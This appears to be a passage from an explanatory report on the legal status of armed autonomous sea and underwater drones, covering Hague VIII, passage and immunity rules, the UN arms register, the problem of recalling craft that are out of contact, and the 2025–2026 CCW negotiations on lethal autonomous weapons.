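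Nasu and Letts suggest a similar test. A craft designed for a single use is probably a torpedo, while one the navy can recover and reuse probably is not. The label matters because a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed its target. That rule is easy to apply to a torpedo that runs out of fuel, but if a craft can turn around and search again, it may never be clear that it has missed.

The third possibility is a naval mine. The *San Remo Manual*, a 1994 expert guide, defines a mine as an explosive device laid in the water or on or under the seabed to sink ships or keep them away. States that lay mines must record their locations and warn shipping. Nasu and Letts doubt that these rules fit well with a mobile craft that is itself the explosive. They call such craft hybrids and expect a compromise between naval powers and coastal states. *The Unresolved Legal Status of Maritime Drones*,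 published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, recommends that states decide case by case because the craft differ too much for a single status.

### What the status changes

The consequences differ most for passage and for the right to fight.

| | Warship | Other state vessel | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage through foreign territorial waters | Yes, if "innocent"; some states demand notice or permission | Yes, if "innocent" | No |
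| Immunity from other states' jurisdiction | Yes | Yes, on non-commercial state service | Disputed; may follow from state ownership or use |
| Right to fight | May attack, search merchant ships and enforce a blockade | None of its own, apart from self-defence | None of its own; the state uses it under the rules on weapons |

Passage is "innocent" if a ship crosses without delay and without harming the coastal state's peace, good order or security. Classifying an autonomous craft as a warship would not guarantee that its passage counts as innocent. Nasu and Letts expect some coastal states to regard a machine that can start a lethal attack by itself as a threat wherever it goes. They also warn that naval powers could damage their own interests by broadening the definition of a warship, since coastal states might respond by restricting crewed warships too. As one compromise, they suggest letting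 autonomous craft pass with their targeting systems switched off.

Immunity depends less on whether a device is classed as a vessel or a weapon. In December 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American underwater glider in the South China Sea as the survey ship *Bowditch* was recovering it. Nasu and Letts argue that China had no right to take it, whatever its classification, because it was US government property. *From technology to law* argues more cautiously that being a weapon does not in itself give a device immunity, but that its role in the armed forces might.

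For a navy, the least useful legal status a craft can have is that of a ship but not a warship. Such a craft could take part in an attack only as an extension of a warship that launched it and kept sufficient control. The US handbook accepts launching from a warship as an alternative to warship status, so even the US Navy does not need to win the argument about remote crews to use armed drones.

Status could also affect how a crisis escalates. According to *From technology to law*, an attack on a warship can count as an "armed attack", which entitles a state to use force in self-defence, while an attack on a weapon might be only an unlawful use of force. A coastal state that destroyed an intruding drone would therefore run a greater legal risk if the drone were a warship. This distinction would matter less to the United States, whose handbook rejects the view that only the gravest uses of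 force are armed attacks.

### Pollution and nuclear power

Armed craft that stay at sea for long periods need a lasting source of energy. UNIDIR notes that slow craft might draw power from ocean currents, but that fast ones need far more power, from batteries, diesel or gas. It asks whether states should have to recover craft at the end of their working lives, and what a lost craft's fuel and explosives might do to the sea. It also asks whether nuclear-powered autonomous craft should be banned because of the risk of a catastrophic accident. UNIDIR does not argue for a ban, but the case for precaution is easy to see, because a reactor would suit a fast craft on a long mission and nobody would be on board to deal with a fault.

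The Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states to protect the marine environment and control pollution, but Article 236 exempts warships and other state vessels on non-commercial service. States need only ensure that these vessels act consistently with the convention as far as reasonable and practicable, without impairing their operations. UNIDIR quotes part of the article in a footnote but leaves out the words that create the exemption, so a reader could easily think the duties are stricter than they are.

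The exemption covers vessels and aircraft but does not mention weapons. A navy that called its craft a weapon to avoid a vessel's duties might therefore lose the exemption, although it could argue that a warship's exemption covers whatever the warship launches. States also have a general obligation not to damage the environment of other states or of areas beyond national jurisdiction.

### The UN arms register

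The UN defines warships differently for its Register of Conventional Arms, which the General Assembly created in 1991 to discourage arms build-ups. States report their imports and exports of major weapons to the register each year. A vessel armed for military use, crewed or not, counts as a warship if it displaces at least 500 tonnes or can launch missiles or torpedoes with a range of at least 25 kilometres.

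García García and colleagues examined 60 programmes for uncrewed military craft in 17 countries, using public information from 2019 to 2024. Almost half of the craft were armed or could be. None with a known weight exceeded 500 tonnes, and most of the armed ones displaced between one and ten tonnes and carried missiles with a range under 11 kilometres. At least one craft, the Turkish Marlin, did qualify because it had fired a missile with a range of 40 to 50 kilometres. But states are not currently expected to report sales of most armed sea drones.

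The study proposes four remedies. States could say which of the vessels they already report are uncrewed, but this would reveal little because few uncrewed vessels meet the current thresholds. They could lower the thresholds for all vessels, which might also bring in coastal patrol boats that pose no threat. They could add a subcategory for uncrewed craft with its own thresholds, or create a new category. The subcategory looks the most promising, since states made similar changes for uncrewed combat aircraft in 2016 and uncrewed attack helicopters in 2022.

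None of these changes would reveal much about drones that a country builds for itself. States are invited to report purchases from their own industries to the register, but few do.

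## Control without contact, and limits on time and movement

A navy needs some way of stopping its armed craft when the fighting ends, whether it calls the craft a vessel or a weapon. Under water, stopping the craft may be impossible for weeks at a time. In its conclusions, UNIDIR singled out this problem as needing "much deeper reflection".

### Why messages rarely get through

Seawater conducts electricity and therefore absorbs radio waves. The high frequencies that carry video and satellite links fade within a metre. Very low frequencies reach some tens of metres down, but they need huge transmitters on land and carry little more than short text messages. Sound travels much farther, but at only about 1,500 metres per second, so sending a question to a craft 100 kilometres away and getting an answer takes more than two minutes. Echoes off the surface and the seabed also blur the signal,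 and an enemy can listen to it.

A craft can also come up and raise an aerial, which gives it satellite contact and GPS but exposes it to radar. UNIDIR expected better technology to solve some of these problems, but not soon for the most ambitious missions, such as tracking a submarine over long distances or lying in wait for a target.

UNIDIR calls the second kind "long-loiter" missions. A crewed submarine eventually has to return to port, but Sparrow and Lucas point out that an uncrewed craft needs no oxygen or change of crew. They also foresee navies laying large arrays of sensors that would send targeting information directly to a few armed craft waiting nearby, so the craft would be in regular contact, but only with other machines.

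During a weapon's long wait, a government may change its aims or make peace. UNIDIR asks how a commander could exercise responsibility over the weapon then, and how anyone could verify that control. It also asks how a navy would know that a craft out of contact was working properly and that nobody had tampered with it.

Navies faced a version of this problem when poor communication forced them, as UNIDIR notes, to give their captains great freedom. But a captain out of touch with home could still learn from a passing ship that the war was over and decide whether to believe it, while a submerged weapon has nobody on board who could do so.

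### Silence by choice

UNIDIR separates whether contact is possible from whether it is desirable. Engineers may gradually solve the technical problem, but however good the equipment becomes, a navy may still prefer silence. Any transmission can give away a submerged craft, and an enemy could try to jam or take over any open channel.

While the craft is silent, the navy also cannot recall it, change its orders, check its condition or find out where it is. UNIDIR considers these abilities crucial for obeying IHL and for holding people accountable. It calls this a paradox, since the main military attraction of autonomy at sea is also "the factor of greatest concern".

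The paradox is harder to escape for some messages than for others. A recall order only has to travel one way. Submarines already receive very-low-frequency broadcasts without transmitting, and an uncrewed craft could do the same if it stayed shallow enough or trailed an aerial. The navy would not know whether the order had arrived, but it could keep sending it. To get a target approved, however, the craft would have to send its evidence to a person, so the navy would have to choose between stealth and control.

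Radio silence also protects a craft only partly from interference. UNIDIR warns that more autonomous systems depend more on their software, which an enemy may attack instead of the radio link. Someone who corrupted the software before launch would need no radio link afterwards, and the owners would get no warning from a craft that never reported back.

### Accidents and secrecy

UNIDIR is particularly worried about peacetime, when an armed craft out of contact with its operators might attack or collide with another country's warship. The warship would be a lawful target in a war, but during tensions the incident could bring retaliation and start a wider conflict. UNIDIR asks whether the absence of a human decision would make the situation worse.

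The government responsible could say that nobody had ordered the attack, which might help a little at first. But it would have trouble proving this, since a malfunction and a deliberate instruction can leave the same wreck, and it would have trouble promising that the attack would not happen again. If ten more craft were at sea with the same software and nobody could reach them, the other side would have good reason to start hunting them.

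Secrecy adds to the danger, because governments see much less of what happens under water than they do of troop movements or satellite launches. UNIDIR adds that a rival may find uncrewed craft more threatening than crewed ones because it assumes that a navy with no sailors at risk will act more recklessly. UNIDIR asks how much transparency states would need, but proposes no measures. Transparency matters for every limit that states might agree on, because an outsider cannot tell whether a submerged craft contains a working timer.

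### Can a person supervise it?

Sparrow and Lucas consider it more feasible to have a person approve each attack by a surface craft than by a submersible. A submersible would have to send data to a base and receive instructions in real time, which could reveal its position, and the network would have to survive enemy attack. They think supervision may work against an opponent too weak to jam or destroy the communication links, but doubt that navies will find it attractive for long.

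This is a prediction about what navies will want, not evidence that unsupervised attacks are acceptable. Supervision is also easier close to home. Navies have long connected harbour mines to the shore by cable, so a person can control them without a radio signal. Supervision is least practical on secret missions far from base, where autonomy is also most useful.

Even if nobody can approve the attack, people can decide beforehand where and for how long the weapon will remain dangerous. States made rules of this kind for mines more than a century ago.

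### What Hague VIII requires

The unrestricted use of mines in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 led states to adopt Hague VIII, the 1907 convention on automatic submarine contact mines. According to Nasu and Letts, its purpose was to protect commercial shipping. It has separate rules for three kinds of weapon, which *From technology to law* sets out:

- A drifting contact mine must become harmless no more than one hour after the side that laid it loses control of it.
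- An anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose. As long as the mooring holds, it can stay armed indefinitely.
- A torpedo must become harmless once it has missed its target.

The first rule requires a drifting mine to disarm itself within an hour of the loss of control, but UNIDIR twice writes that the hour runs from deployment. The error makes little difference for a simple mine, because a crew that drops one over the side loses control of it almost at once.

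A craft with a radio link could remain under human control for months after launch. A rule based on UNIDIR's version of Hague VIII would end every mission after an hour, even under close supervision, whereas one based on the convention's actual wording would let the craft operate for as long as it was supervised. Hague VIII is therefore a better precedent for UNIDIR's concerns than UNIDIR realised, because it already links the time a weapon may stay armed to human control.

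The convention covers only torpedoes and the contact mines of its day, so it does not settle the matter for modern craft. However, Nasu and Letts report that its basic restrictions now guide the use of naval mines generally.

UNIDIR also asked whether a weapon that steers itself is different from one that drifts. A drifting mine is dangerous partly because nobody knows where the current will take it. A craft that can hold its position is more predictable, like an anchored mine, until its navigation fails. But in an hour, a self-propelled craft can also reach shipping lanes that a drifting mine could not. A better test would be whether its operators can predict where it will be, rather than whether it can move.

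### Why CAPTOR drew little protest

CAPTOR, the moored torpedo launcher, lies dormant until a submarine passes that matches a signature people chose in advance. Nobody approves the attack itself. UNIDIR contrasts the lack of concern about CAPTOR with the strict rules on drifting mines, and asks whether people accept it because it hardly moves.

Sparrow and Lucas agree that this is part of the explanation. They first consider an argument for prohibiting armed autonomous submersibles as sophisticated drifting mines. CAPTOR counts against that argument, because navies have used it for decades without much international outcry. But they give three reasons not to assume that other autonomous weapons would be equally acceptable. CAPTOR is fixed in place, so it endangers navigation less than a roaming weapon would. It targets submarines, so people on surface ships may feel they have little to fear.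 And it had not killed any noncombatants by 2016, when they wrote.

The third reason matters most, because it means that public tolerance has not been seriously tested. A clean record shows little unless the weapon has had real chances to make a mistake. Sparrow and Lucas expect opinion to change dramatically the first time an autonomous weapon at sea attacks a merchant or passenger ship.

The American Submarine Launched Mobile Mine, which Nasu and Letts describe, is already an exception to the second reason because it moves and threatens surface ships. However, it stops moving when it reaches a chosen spot, where it waits for a specified target.

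### Ninety days at three knots

A hypothetical mission shows how the possible limits differ. A navy sends out an armed underwater craft for 90 days at a steady speed of 3 nautical miles an hour. Over the whole mission it can travel 6,480 nautical miles, roughly the distance from New York to Southampton and back. It surfaces every 15 days to exchange messages. The navy and its opponent agree a ceasefire on day 20, five days after the craft's last contact, so the order to stop cannot reach it until day 30. The craft remains armed for those ten days and can travel another 720 nautical miles.

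*From technology to law* proposes a new legal limit modelled on Hague VIII. A remotely controlled drone would have to neutralise itself within an hour after its operator lost control, and a supervised drone within an hour after its supervisor lost oversight. A fully autonomous drone would have to do so within an hour after losing contact with its headquarters. A one-way attack drone would have to neutralise itself after missing its target.

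Other possible limits are an expiry date, after which the craft disarms itself whatever has happened, and a patrol area outside which it may not attack. The table compares the limits and shows what happens under each if the aerial breaks and the message on day 30 never arrives.

| Limit | Armed after the ceasefire | If the day-30 contact fails | Possible travel while armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 days | No fixed end | 6,480 nautical miles in 90 days |
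| One hour without contact | None | None | 3 nautical miles after each contact |
| Expiry on day 90 | 10 days | 70 days | 6,480 nautical miles |
| Expiry on day 25 | 5 days | 5 days | 1,800 nautical miles |
| Patrol area only | 10 days | No fixed end | Any distance, but inside the area |

The one-hour rule is by far the safest, but it would make the mission almost pointless because the craft would spend nearly all of the 90 days disarmed. Even on the surface, where contact is easier, an enemy could disarm a whole fleet of drones by jamming their radios for an hour. Navies that want autonomy because they expect jamming are unlikely to accept such a rule.

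An expiry date does not depend on any message, so it still works when other controls have failed. But someone has to choose the date before knowing when the war will end. An early date reduces the danger but also shortens the mission.

A patrol area limits who is at risk during the ten days, though it does not shorten them. The navy can warn ships away from the area, and it knows where to look for a craft that does not return. But a submerged craft has to navigate without GPS. An undetected current of a tenth of a knot would put it 36 nautical miles from its estimated position after 15 days. It could leave a patrol area 20 miles across while its estimated position was still inside.

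An early expiry date and a patrol area would work better together than either would alone. A one-way recall broadcast would also help, if the craft received it. A stricter design would keep the craft disarmed until it received a signal to arm, so it would stay harmless if communication failed. That would suit the peacetime deployments that worried UNIDIR, but an enemy could disable the weapon by blocking the signal.

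Some of the equipment seems to exist already. *From technology to law* describes a Turkish smart mine, the Malaman, that can neutralise itself and that operators can reportedly switch on and off remotely. Sparrow and Lucas argue that autonomous weapons must be able to disarm reliably, on instruction or after a set period. They derive this requirement from the old duty to record where mines are, which is of little use once the mines can move.

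### The limits in the CCW text

Similar limits appeared in the CCW talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Since the early meetings, the members had set up a group of governmental experts (GGE), which worked from 2024 to 2026 on possible elements of an agreement. A provisional draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), listed measures that states "should" take to keep weapons under human judgement and control. They included:

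- restricting the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of attacks
- making sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" giving it a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself
- keeping the weapon within a defined perimeter and using it only against military objects.

None of the measures has a numerical limit. The craft in the example could have a 90-day limit, a large patrol area and a timer, and still be armed ten days into a ceasefire. The words "and/or" allow a timer to replace the ability to switch the weapon off, which is especially important under water. Another of the draft's provisions might be more demanding. It prohibited using a weapon if people could not anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as IHL requires. This requirement becomes harder to meet the longer the craft is out of contact.

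The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), though the session ended in the early hours of 5 September, after the chair proposed to "stop the clock". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the result as significantly watered down, partly at the insistence of Russia and the United States. The final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The loss of the first two matters especially at sea, where a navy that cannot correct a craft for weeks needs it to behave as expected.

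Human Rights Watch does not list the limits on duration, area and self-deactivation among the deletions, but this is only weak evidence that they survived unchanged. Austria complained that important paragraphs had disappeared and that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week.

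According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair also explained that whether a system meets the final definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. The definition covers a system if people specify a class of targets and the system selects the individual target within it. On this reading, CAPTOR is an autonomous weapon because it selects the individual submarine using signatures that people chose. Türkiye stated for the record that the text does not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, which would allow long silent missions.

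### What the November 2026 conference had to decide

The experts asked the CCW's review conference in November to endorse their work and decide what the group should do next. Human Rights Watch reported that 76 states by then supported negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the CCW's members, a majority. But the CCW decides by consensus, and Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of control.

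According to the same United Nations transcript, Austria argued that another mandate only to deliberate would resolve nothing, and asked the conference to let states negotiate a protocol. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. Neither said how long an armed craft may be out of contact, so even if Austria got the mandate it wanted, negotiators would still have to decide whether the craft in the example could go 15 days without contact, or 90.

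The draft's limits on time and area may not have come from UNIDIR's paper. Neither the December 2025 draft nor the chair's presentation of the final report mentions the paper, and Hague VIII had linked time, movement and control long before 2015. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a UNIDIR field manual on autonomous weapons, with scenarios at sea, on land and in the air, and four workshops that UNIDIR scheduled for delegates during the final session. The workshops show that UNIDIR still had access to the negotiators, but not that any state used the 2015 paper.
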